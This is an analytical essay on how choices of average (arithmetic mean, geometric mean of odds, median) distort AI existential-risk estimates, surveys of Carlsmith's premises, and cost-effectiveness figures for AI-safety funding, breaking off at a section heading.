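When several people each estimate all six probabilities in a risk model, someone has to decide whether to average the estimates for each step and then multiply, or to multiply each person's estimates and then average. In one such survey, the two methods gave 18.7% and 2.3% from the same answers, using the same type of average.

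### Five thousand invented respondents

That survey comes from *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), which put a version of the premises to 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates was entering a contest held by the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% and offered prizes for changing its mind. To match the Fund's question, Bates assumed that AGI gets built, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step for the probability that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

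The method comes from a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in a world we might be living in.

The risk was under 1% in about a third of these worlds and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The mean risk was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this pooling rule as an ordinary average of log-odds.

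The choice of average mattered for the contest because the Fund had said that a figure of 3% would greatly change its plans, and that it regarded anything outside 7% to 35% as a major update. A result of 1.6% would therefore have been dramatic, while 9.65% was within the Fund's range.

Most of the products are low because high answers at other steps can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the product. Bates is right about this effect, but it doesn't lower the mean. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their median is 9% and their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%, but their mean is 25%, the product of the two steps' 50% means. As long as the draws at different steps are independent, the mean of the products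 equals the product of the means, however uncertain each step is.

Bates describes the result as a fall from 18.7% when one ignores uncertainty to 1.6% when one includes it. Much of that fall comes from the averaging rule. The 18.7% is the product of six step averages, each a geometric mean of odds, which lies closer to the nearer extreme than the plain mean does. For answers of 50% and 99% it gives 91% rather than 74.5%, and for 50% and 1% it gives 9% rather than 25.5%. The step averages ran from 57% to 97%, so the rule raised the 18.7% figure, while the simulation's products were mostly small, so it lowered the 1.6% figure. When a commenter asked for plain means at each step, Bates multiplied them and got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulation's mean, so including the uncertainty barely changed the mean.

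The 1.6% also depends on a few respondents. Ten of the 42 gave at least one answer below 10%, and one of them gave four such answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### What would a fair bet be?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to explain why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is an even chance of none, so nobody should be surprised to find none. They were estimating a count, and the mean of a count may be of little use for judging the chance that it is zero.

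Bates's simulation produces probabilities, and averaging the possible probabilities of an event, weighted by how likely each one is, simply gives the probability of the event. Ted Sanders pointed out the difference from the alien case in 2023, after Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest and gave the essay a third prize of $25,000. (The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.)

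A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation expressed the objection as a bet in which a fair coin toss decides whether the next coin tossed is one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is 9.9%, so the example rules out using that. Bates's rule still gives the correct 50%, because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out.

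The same commenter then found an example that does separate the two. You win only if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The odds are 0.0101 and 0.961, their geometric mean is 0.0985, and converting that back gives a probability of 9.0%. (The comment gives 9.85%, which is the odds before conversion.)

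If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, you gain $5 on average by taking the bet. Someone who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and would refuse. Over 1,000 rounds, with the second coin chosen afresh each time, they would miss out on about $5,000.

Bates's own results have a similar problem. If 7.6% of the worlds we might live in have a risk of at least 35%, those worlds alone contribute 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, concluded that the headline figure should have been the mean probability, 9.7%.

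Bates mildly preferred the geometric mean of odds but cared more that no single number should replace the distribution. Bates gave the example of a shop that orders trousers for the average number of human legs, about 1.97, and sells none. Another example was a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the owner learns that the risk is 50% when a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise, the owner should find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we are in, but until the owner finds out, the fair price of fire insurance still depends on the mean.

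Unlike the wiring, the simulated worlds may not be cases anyone could find out about. Respondents gave one number for each step. Someone who thinks pure chance will settle the outcome in 2040 might answer 50%, and so might someone who thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless but can't tell which. Only the second person has two kinds of world in mind, but the survey records the same answer from both. The spread in Bates's results therefore measures how much the respondents disagreed. "A third of worlds have a risk under 1%" means that a third of the random combinations of their estimates multiply to less than 1%.

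### Keeping each person's answers together

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, thought the dispute over averages had distracted people from the bigger error of treating answers to different steps as independent. A person who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the others, and mixing different people's answers across steps removes that correlation.

Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, so the mean of the two is 47%. If a computer instead draws each step from one of them at random, it draws all six from the pessimist only about once in 64 tries, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Nearly all the simulated respondents combine answers from both people and so match neither.

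Bates later multiplied each real respondent's own answers, again in reply to a comment. With the figures already given, that makes it possible to compare four calculations on one survey:

| Calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
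| Average the answers to a direct question about the whole risk | not given | 23.2% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, from 9.65% to 17.3%. Bates estimated from these figures that mixing answers across people had cut the result by about half, and thought this was acceptable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. That is reasonable for the 1.6% figure, but mixing moves the mean from slightly above the Future Fund's 15% to well below it.

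The bottom row is more troubling because respondents' direct answers about the whole risk conflict with their answers about its steps, and no choice of average can fix that. Bates wrote that respondents were consistent, since their direct answers averaged 23.2% and the step averages multiplied to 18.7%. But each direct answer is one person's total, so the comparable figure is the average of each person's own product, which is 2.3%. Averaged the same way, and for largely the same people, the direct answers are ten times as high.

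More recent models avoid mixing different experts' answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also draws its inputs at random thousands of times, but takes all the inputs in each draw from one expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's answers stay together. In *What are the odds?* (2025), Grossi makes a related objection to a different multi-step model of AI risk, arguing that the probability of doom is higher than it first appears because the model's layers are related.

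### When the geometric mean of odds is a good choice

Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds for combining the final forecasts of several people. The coin bets instead involve one person who is unsure which of two probabilities applies. In a group, each forecaster may have seen only part of the evidence, so the best combined forecast need not be the plain average.

One argument for combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds is that the result doesn't depend on whether forecasters update before or after combining. Suppose two people give an event 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that should double the odds. With the geometric mean of odds, they get 40% whether they combine their forecasts first (giving 25%) and then update, or update first and then combine. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 46% and updating first gives 42%. Critics reply that new evidence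 should also change how much one trusts each forecaster, and that the arithmetic mean is consistent too once the weights are adjusted for this.

Sevilla relied more on track records and said that the geometric mean of odds gives the best results on complex events. Decent evidence supports this. One forum user compared several rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions using Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each score by at least 0.013, more than any change of rule did.

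Results for AI forecasters are weaker. *ForecastBench* (2024), an AI forecasting benchmark, combined the predictions of its three best models and got scores of 0.194 with geometric rules and 0.197 with the median, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds over repeated runs of an AI forecaster did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Where it did help, part of the reason was that a crashed run counts as a forecast of 50%, which distorts the log-odds average less. If four runs forecast 95% and a fifth crashes, the arithmetic mean falls by 9 points and the log-odds average by only 4.

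People also disagree about what the good track record of the geometric mean of odds shows. It usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, which helps if the forecasters are too timid. Metaculus users were clearly too timid before 2020 and much less so afterwards. Nobody can check whether people who estimate extinction risk are too timid or too bold, so a rule that works for elections and product launches may not work for extinction risk. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out conditions under which the geometric mean of odds is exactly right, such as when two forecasters repeat the same evidence.

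The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds can both give one person too much influence. If one of ten forecasters answers 100%, the arithmetic mean is at least 10% whatever the other nine think. If one instead answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero. Bates handled this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Sevilla suggested replacing answers below the group's 5th percentile or above its 95th with the values at those percentiles.

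A less familiar drawback of the geometric rule is that, with more than two outcomes, the result for one can depend on how the others are grouped. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example with two forecasts for three outcomes, one of 60%, 36% and 4% and the other of 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric rule combines them into 75%, 15% and 10%, so the figure for the first outcome equals the higher of its two forecasts. If the other two outcomes are merged into "anything else" before combining, the first outcome gets only 68%. The arithmetic mean gives it 67.5% either way. A combined extinction risk calculated with the geometric rule could shift in the same way depending on whether the survey listed extinction from other causes as a separate answer.

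One calculation can use both means for different purposes. The commenter from the FTX Foundation suggested combining the experts' answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over any remaining uncertainty before betting. Sevilla similarly advises, in general, using the geometric mean of odds for people's all-things-considered forecasts and the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates's simulated worlds are much closer to such models, since we can live in only one of them.

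### Above the median and below the mean

On ESPAI's main extinction question, AI researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Bates's 9.65% is almost twice that median but far below that mean, so a reader could conclude that Bates's respondents were either more worried or less worried than AI researchers in general, depending on which figure they compared it with.

Bates's median and mean are both about 40% lower than those of the researchers surveyed in ESPAI. Bates reports that slightly more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk under 3%, so the median was about 3%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The mean was 9.65%, compared with 16.2%. ESPAI has no published figure comparable to Bates's headline 1.6%.

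A narrower set of answers wouldn't have caused this trouble. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models, asked the same ESPAI question, gave answers with a mean of 10.2% and a median of 10.0%. Bates's mean is slightly below both. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers' answers.

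Even the like-with-like comparison is inexact, because the questions differ. Bates asked about out-of-control AGI, assuming that AGI gets built and excluding deliberate misuse. ESPAI's main question did not assume that AGI gets built and covered any way AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Assuming AGI should raise Bates's figures, while excluding misuse should lower them. The simulation also lowered Bates's mean by mixing different people's answers. When each person's answers are kept together, the mean is 17.3%, slightly above the researchers' 16.2%, so the apparent 40% gap in the means may come entirely from the simulation.

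### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and give a probability for each premise. They answered alone at first, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Good Judgment published the median of the final answers:

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
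|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six, as an overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%. Carlsmith's estimate is five times the 1% and about 25 times the 0.2%. Carlsmith has pointed out the mismatch and uses the 1% figure when describing their view.

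The product of medians is what one gets from a median-parameter run of Carlsmith's model, and it needn't match the median of anybody's totals. Three forecasters and two steps are enough to show why:

| | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 36% |

Multiplying the median estimates for the two steps gives 16%, but multiplying each forecaster's own estimates and then taking the median gives 36%. Only one forecaster finds each step likely, and that high estimate doesn't raise the step's median. A and B each find a different step likely, so most of the group has a product of 36%.

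Multiplying medians can also give too high a figure. If C answers 90% to both steps, both medians become 90% and their product is 81%, while the median of the forecasters' own products is still 36%. Changing only C's answers moves the product of medians from less than half the median product to more than double it.

Multiplying means can also give the wrong answer. In the table, the mean for each step is 56.7%, and the two means multiply to 32.1%, but the mean of the three products is 29.3%. Means multiply correctly only if answers to one step are uncorrelated with answers to the others. Here, the forecasters who are high on one step are low on the other, so the product of the means is too high. Bates's survey had the opposite pattern, and the product of the means was too low.

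The mismatch affects comparisons with other surveys. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. That looks rather high next to Good Judgment's 0.2% but rather low next to the 1%. The 1% is the better match because, like the 0.38%, it is a median of people's overall answers. The events still differ, since humanity permanently losing control without dying out would count under Carlsmith's definition but not the XPT's, and the XPT allowed 30 more years.

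### Other reasons for the gap

The arithmetic of medians may explain only part of the fivefold difference between 0.2% and 1%. Readers can't tell how much from the published medians, because those don't include each person's combination of answers. Good Judgment's reviewers put their individual answers in a public spreadsheet, but those answers predate the group discussion and the final update, so multiplying them row by row wouldn't settle the question.

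Forecasters may also have failed to assume the earlier premises when answering the later ones. For the fifth premise, they are supposed to assume that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who instead estimates the chance that AI disempowers humanity starting from today's world will answer too low. If the median for disempowerment had been 24% instead of 5%, the product would have been 1%, with every other answer unchanged.

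People also avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a step is 99% certain may write 90% because 99% feels overconfident. That is a difference of only 9 percentage points on one step, but over six such steps the combined probability falls from 94% to 53%. Critics of step-by-step models use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for this error and for failing to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. Good Judgment addressed the problem in its survey by asking forecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given without the steps, and in which direction.

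The same habit can inflate the overall answer. Someone whose steps multiply to 0.2% may well write 1% for the total, since 1% is a natural way to say "very unlikely". Definitions also caused trouble. One superforecaster read "strategic awareness" in two ways and gave a set of answers for each, which Carlsmith averaged. Others left questions blank or wrote answers like "less than 0.5%", so the medians for different premises don't all come from the same people.

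Other answers from the same project suggest a higher risk. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, but that is again a product of medians, and its deadline is 130 years later than Carlsmith's.

The number of steps also matters. Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Carlsmith's report, left out the premise about incentives and merged the last three premises into one. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for a premise like alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe after that, which multiply to 77%, and treated this as a lower bound. Soares objected that Carlsmith's structure makes catastrophe depend on several things all going wrong, when survival depends on several things all going right. Most of the gap between 77% and 0.2% is real disagreement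 about AI. But someone who sees only the two products can't tell how much of the gap comes from the forecasters' beliefs and how much from how the model divides them into steps, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for the total as well as the steps.

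## Cost-effectiveness averages and the typical result

Analysts who estimate the cost-effectiveness of work on AI risk, meaning the good it does per unit of money, nearly always report a mean. They do this because the median result of almost any project meant to prevent a catastrophe is zero, since the project changes nothing if no catastrophe was coming or if one comes anyway. A funder can't rank projects by a number that is zero for good and bad ones alike. Means differ between projects and, unlike medians, can be added together, but a project's mean is often a result it could never produce.

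### What happens in one run

In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities released a model that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation whose input distributions the user can change. Each run draws values for the inputs, such as how much the project could change the risk and how long humanity would otherwise last. It then randomly determines whether the project works, backfires or does nothing, and whether a catastrophe happens. The run records zero unless the project caused or prevented a catastrophe.

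A simpler model that multiplied the value of success by its probability would give the same mean, but the random draws also show how often the money achieves nothing. One user tried the default settings for an "AI misalignment megaproject" costing $8 billion to $28 billion, and reported a mean of 154 DALYs per $1,000, with no effect in more than 99.6% of runs. The user had guessed that a project that large would have some effect in over 10% of cases. If fewer than 0.4% of runs had any effect, those runs must average at least 38,500 DALYs per $1,000, or 250 times the overall mean.

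### A mean of 16,500 and a median of zero

The same user's defaults gave the megaproject a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had one, there was a 70% chance that the effect was good and a 30% chance that it was harmful. Suppose success is worth 1,000,000 units and harm costs 300,000:

| Result | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.3% | 0 |
| Success | 1.89% | 1,000,000 |
| Harm | 0.81% | −300,000 |

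The mean is 0.0189 × 1,000,000 − 0.0081 × 300,000, or about 16,500 units. The median is zero, as is every other whole percentile from the 1st to the 98th.

The project will probably do nothing, but if it succeeds, it will do about 60 times as much good as the mean. Someone who sees only the mean may wrongly conclude that the project will probably do about 16,500 units of good.

A median of zero does not show that the project is worthless, though someone who sees only the median may conclude that it is. The median would still be zero if success were worth a billion units, or if the project could only do harm. In the discussion of the model, one commenter thought a 3% chance of success was far too low for more than $8 billion. The developers replied that money alone might not solve the technical problems or get the solutions adopted. Doubling the chance of an effect would double the mean to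 about 33,000 but leave the median at zero, so someone who looks only at medians would not see this disagreement.

### Why 150,000 runs are too few

An example this simple doesn't need a simulation, though 150,000 runs would typically estimate its mean to within about 2%. But Rethink Priorities found that when the full model includes the long-run future, the mean from 150,000 runs switches between positive and negative, and stabilizes only after billions of runs.

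Rarity alone can cause this. If the values in the table stay the same but only one run in 100,000 has any effect, the true mean is 6.1 units. A batch of 150,000 runs then contains an average of 1.5 runs with an effect, and the typical error in its mean is 7.0 units, which is larger than the true mean. About 22% of batches contain no runs with an effect, so their mean is exactly zero. Another 13% or so have a negative mean, usually because they contain a harmful run and no successful one. With a billion runs, the typical error falls below 0.1 units.

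In the real model, the value of each success or failure also varies enormously, depending mainly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on the charts but still accounted for a large share of the mean.

More runs reduce the sampling noise, but they can't correct the inputs. The model draws each input independently, and its developers acknowledge that the mean could become massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity later spreads quickly. One commenter thought the default settings undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. A developer replied that the expected value of surviving into the far future was probably infinite, if not undefined. A model that included such a value would have no finite mean, however many runs it used.

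### Should a funder maximise the mean?

The usual argument for maximising the mean is that luck evens out over many decisions. Suppose funders back 100 independent projects like the one in the table, each with a median of zero. There is an 85% chance that at least one succeeds, and the median total is 1.7 million units, close to the mean of 1.65 million.

Suppose each of 100 funders could instead buy 10,000 units for certain. A funder who dislikes gambling might well prefer that, but if all 100 choose it, they produce a total of 1 million units, well below the median total from the risky projects they gave up. The people who benefit have no reason to care which funder's project succeeded.

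The argument assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI safety. If AI turns out to be easy to control, nearly every project to control it was unnecessary, and if the problem is hopeless, nearly all of them fail. The median combined benefit of a hundred projects may therefore be zero if they can only succeed in the same few futures.

A funder may also care about making a difference, and about not making things worse. In a companion report, Rethink Priorities tests how much this matters by comparing hypothetical ways to spend $100 million on existential risk, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. One project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 45% chance of doing harm. Its mean is 806 DALYs per $1,000, about 42 times the report's figure for malaria nets. Yet for a funder even slightly averse to having no effect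 or doing harm, it is worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance that the effect is good, can still be better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion.

The researcher who set the "moderate" level of risk aversion relied on intuition and a Twitter poll that asked whether people would save 10 lives for certain or gamble on saving 1,000. Someone who maximises the mean takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than 5%, which became the benchmark. By that standard, a funder would choose a certain 10,000 units over the project in the table, because the project has only a 1.9% chance of success.

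The companion report also considers a less demanding view, on which lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference even if no catastrophe would have happened. A funder who takes this view can dislike harmful or useless projects without treating a grant as wasted whenever the risk it reduced would never have materialized. This view seems the better form of caution for work on rare events, because the stricter one would also count most fire doors as failures, given that most are never needed in a fire.

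### Dollars per life and lives per dollar

Even people who agree to use a mean can average the wrong quantity. Lorenzo Buonanno's 2022 forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, and dividing the cost by that average gives $100 per life. But the three possible costs per life are $10,000, $100 and about $50, and their mean is about $3,400. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the project saves one life.

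For a fixed cost and an uncertain positive effect, the mean cost per life is always higher than the cost per expected life. EdoArad (2023), in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, calculates that for a lognormal effect the mean cost per life is too high by a factor of exp(σ²), which is 2.7 when σ is 1 and 55 when σ is 2. Medians don't have this problem, because the median cost per life is the cost divided by the median number of lives.

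If a project might save nobody, its mean cost per life saved is infinite or undefined, as a commenter on EdoArad's post pointed out. The mean is therefore unusable for most work on existential risk. Harmful outcomes also distort it. If a $10,000 project might kill one person, that outcome has a "cost per life saved" of −$10,000, which lowers the mean and makes the project look cheaper.

Buonanno lists three forum analyses that averaged cost per effect. In a review of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, correcting this error changed a result by an order of magnitude. In the other two analyses, one of which was about funding scientific research, the two methods gave 54 and 31 in one case and 19 and 12 in the other. The review used dollars per year of healthy life because such figures are easier to read than tiny fractions of a year per dollar.

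Buonanno first proposed dividing the mean cost by the mean effect. That works in the first example, but commenters objected that it fails when the cost is uncertain. Suppose each run of a project is certain to save one life, and the true cost per run is equally likely to be $10, $1,000 or $1,990. Dividing the mean cost by the mean effect gives $1,000 per life. But a $6,000 donation would save 600, 6 or about 3 lives, depending on the true cost. The average is 203 lives, or about $30 per life. In late 2023 Buonanno accepted the objection and rewrote the post to recommend the mean effect per dollar in almost all cases.

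| Method | Cost $10,000; saves 1, 100 or 199 lives | Saves 1 life; costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of cost per life | $3,383 | $1,000 |
| Mean cost divided by mean lives | $100 | $1,000 |
| Inverse of mean lives per dollar | $100 | $30 |

The $1,000 in the right-hand column is the correct figure for a funder who commits to many different projects of this kind and pays whatever each one costs. *In Cost-Effectiveness Analyses, when should we take the Expected Value?* (EdoArad, 2024) makes a similar distinction with two suppliers of mosquito nets. One supplier's nets vary in price but average $1, so $1 million buys about a million of them. The other supplier will charge the same price for every net, and that price is equally likely to be $0.01 or $1.99. The expected price is again $1, but $1 million buys either 100 million nets or about half a million, an average of about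 50 million.

Not everyone accepts the mean effect per dollar as the default. Michael St. Jules, commenting on EdoArad's first post, warned that it can make a harmful project look good. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving one life for $1,000 and a 90% chance of spending $1 million and killing one person. On average it causes a net 0.8 deaths, but its mean effect per dollar is positive, at about one life saved per $10,000, because the successful case costs so little.

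The two sides have different spending decisions in mind. A donor usually knows how much to give but not how much the money will buy, while someone starting a charity may not know how much it will spend. If the budget is fixed, the methods in the last two rows of the table give the same answer, provided "lives" means everything the budget buys. The safest approach is to decide on an amount first and then estimate the mean effect of spending it.

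### Published estimates of AI-safety work

Few people publish cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public analyses like those of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most replies explained why there were almost none. Analysts would have to invent highly uncertain inputs, and changing those inputs would radically change the results. Large funders make estimates but have little incentive to publish them. By April 2026, the funding platform Manifund had published one analysis, of YouTubers who cover AI safety, and had no others planned.

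*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates that a new graduate who becomes a safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. Hazem calls this figure an expected value but chose sceptical inputs to establish a floor, so it is better read as a lower bound on the mean. The calculation also multiplies single numbers, including one date for AGI, which gives a true mean only if each input is a mean and the inputs are independent.

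Again, the typical result is that the researcher does not prevent the catastrophe. Hazem values the researcher's whole career at $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each, and puts about 90 billion present and future people at stake. Those figures imply a chance of about one in 26 million that this researcher prevents the catastrophe.

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the article gave the group's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when its published figure was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. If the article's dollar estimate scales in proportion to the risk, as Hazem says it does for lower values, correcting the risk would make it around $170 million a year. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

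The estimate also leaves out the possibility of harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, commented that the hard part is making one's impact positive. Another commenter suggested starting from Rethink Priorities' defaults for a small AI project, which by then gave a 96.4% chance of no effect and still gave a 30% chance that the effect, if there was one, would be harmful.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, calls its central figure a "median", but it is an expected value. The post multiplies 500 billion years of life at stake by a 50% chance that the field achieves a 5% reduction in risk, then divides by 2,500 researchers to get 5 million years each. Even if extinction were otherwise certain, as the calculation implicitly assumes, the whole field would make no difference in 97.5% of cases, so the true median is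 zero. The post also drops its high estimate, in which everyone lives for 10¹⁰⁰ years, because the number was too large for the calculator. Leaving it out would be harmless for a median, but even a one-in-10⁸⁰ chance of that future would add 10²⁰ years per person to a mean.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) highlights two different statistics. The abstract says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is optimal in most scenarios, which is a count of scenarios that pass a threshold. The introduction gives the average optimal share across simulations, which exceeds 8%. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk of extinction from between 0% and 2% and varying how well spending works. The mean optimal share was 8.1% of GDP, with 65.1% of simulations at 1% or more and 33.1% at exactly zero.

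This mean is an average of optimal decisions, which may differ from the best decision under uncertainty. Each simulation calculates the optimal amount for someone who knows how effective spending is. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Jones's baseline case, with an optimal share of 15.8%, is correct, and that otherwise spending achieves nothing. The average optimal share is about 1.6%. But someone who must choose without knowing which case is true should spend nothing, because in this model a one-in-ten chance of removing a risk is worth the same as removing a risk one-tenth the size, and Jones finds that a risk that small doesn't justify any spending. At even odds, the two figures are close, with an average of 7.9% and a best choice of 8.3%.

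Summaries of Jones's paper have confused its two headline results. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post from October 2025, gives the conclusion as "between 1-8% of GDP annually", which turns a threshold and a mean into the ends of a range. A column on the Indian news site DT Next reported that spending at least 1% was justified in "almost every scenario". That fits the dozen cases Jones worked out individually, which all came out above 5%, but no spending was justified in a third of the simulations.

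*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a lower bound as its main result. It finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even with risk estimates at the bottom of the range among AI experts. This figure and Jones's 8.1% are close but measure different things. The 10% is what it would be worth paying forever to be certain of a good outcome, while the 8.1% is an average of the best amounts to spend for a decade or so on reducing a risk that spending can only partly remove.

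## Using a median arrival year in an expected-value calculation

The good that a project does often depends on when AGI arrives, so estimating its expected value requires a forecast of that date. Forecasters usually publish a median. Suppose a grant-maker reads that the median for AGI is ten years away, and that a charity does 100 units of good a year on average. The charity's work will end when AGI arrives or after 30 years, whichever comes first. The grant-maker may multiply ten by 100 and call the result, 1,000 units, an expected value because the 100 is one. But the ten is a median, so the result is not the expected total. If the forecast is the lognormal curve from the earlier worked example, with a median of 10 years and a σ of 1, the expected total is about 1,300 units.

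That sum is too low by a bit less than a quarter. Treating the median as a deadline is cruder and can make a good project look worthless.

### The median as a deadline

In the worked example, a project that takes 12 years to pay off has a 43% chance of doing so before AGI arrives, so it keeps 43% of its value. A project that takes 6 years keeps 70%. To someone who plans for AGI in ten years, the first project looks pointless and the second looks safe.

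| Years until the project pays off | Value kept if the median is a deadline | Value kept under the full forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 89% |
| 6 | 100% | 70% |
| 9 | 100% | 54% |
| 12 | 0% | 43% |
| 20 | 0% | 24% |

Treating the median arrival year as a deadline gives a 9-year project full value and a 12-year project none, although the real chance of being in time is only 11 percentage points lower for the longer project. This amounts to valuing each project at its median result, which is full success if the project is more likely than not to be in time and zero otherwise.

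In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect, counting the planning, the publishing deal, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to take it up. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no obstacle. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it had seemed.

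A forecast of earlier arrival reduces the value further, but not to zero. Ord published *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. A book begun that month would have its effect in March 2031, three months after the median. Under Kokotajlo's full distribution, the book keeps nearly half its value, though someone who treated his median as a deadline would count it as worthless.

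Whether to write the book then depends on the alternatives. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that a 20% cut may not matter much when the slow project would do ten times as much good as the quick one. A project ten times as good as one with immediate benefits is the better choice whenever it has more than a 10% chance of finishing before AGI. In the worked example, this includes projects that take up to 36 years. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord describes in the interview as giving a 90% chance of AGI within 14 years, the limit is 14 years.

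The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this argument. Ord's two examples both succeeded: Giving What We Can, a charity pledge he co-founded that more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed a decade ago. Someone choosing a project today doesn't know whether theirs will succeed. If one new organisation in five achieves a tenfold payoff and the rest achieve nothing, the expected payoff is only twofold, and the founder then needs a better than even chance that the payoff will come before AGI.

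Ord also suspects that people avoid slow projects because they picture themselves with a finished manuscript on the day AI makes it irrelevant. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, points out that feeling like a "chump" is different from having made the wrong decision. The regret would be real, but only in one possible future, and people deciding whether to start a slow project have to consider the others too.

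### Benefits that stop when AGI arrives

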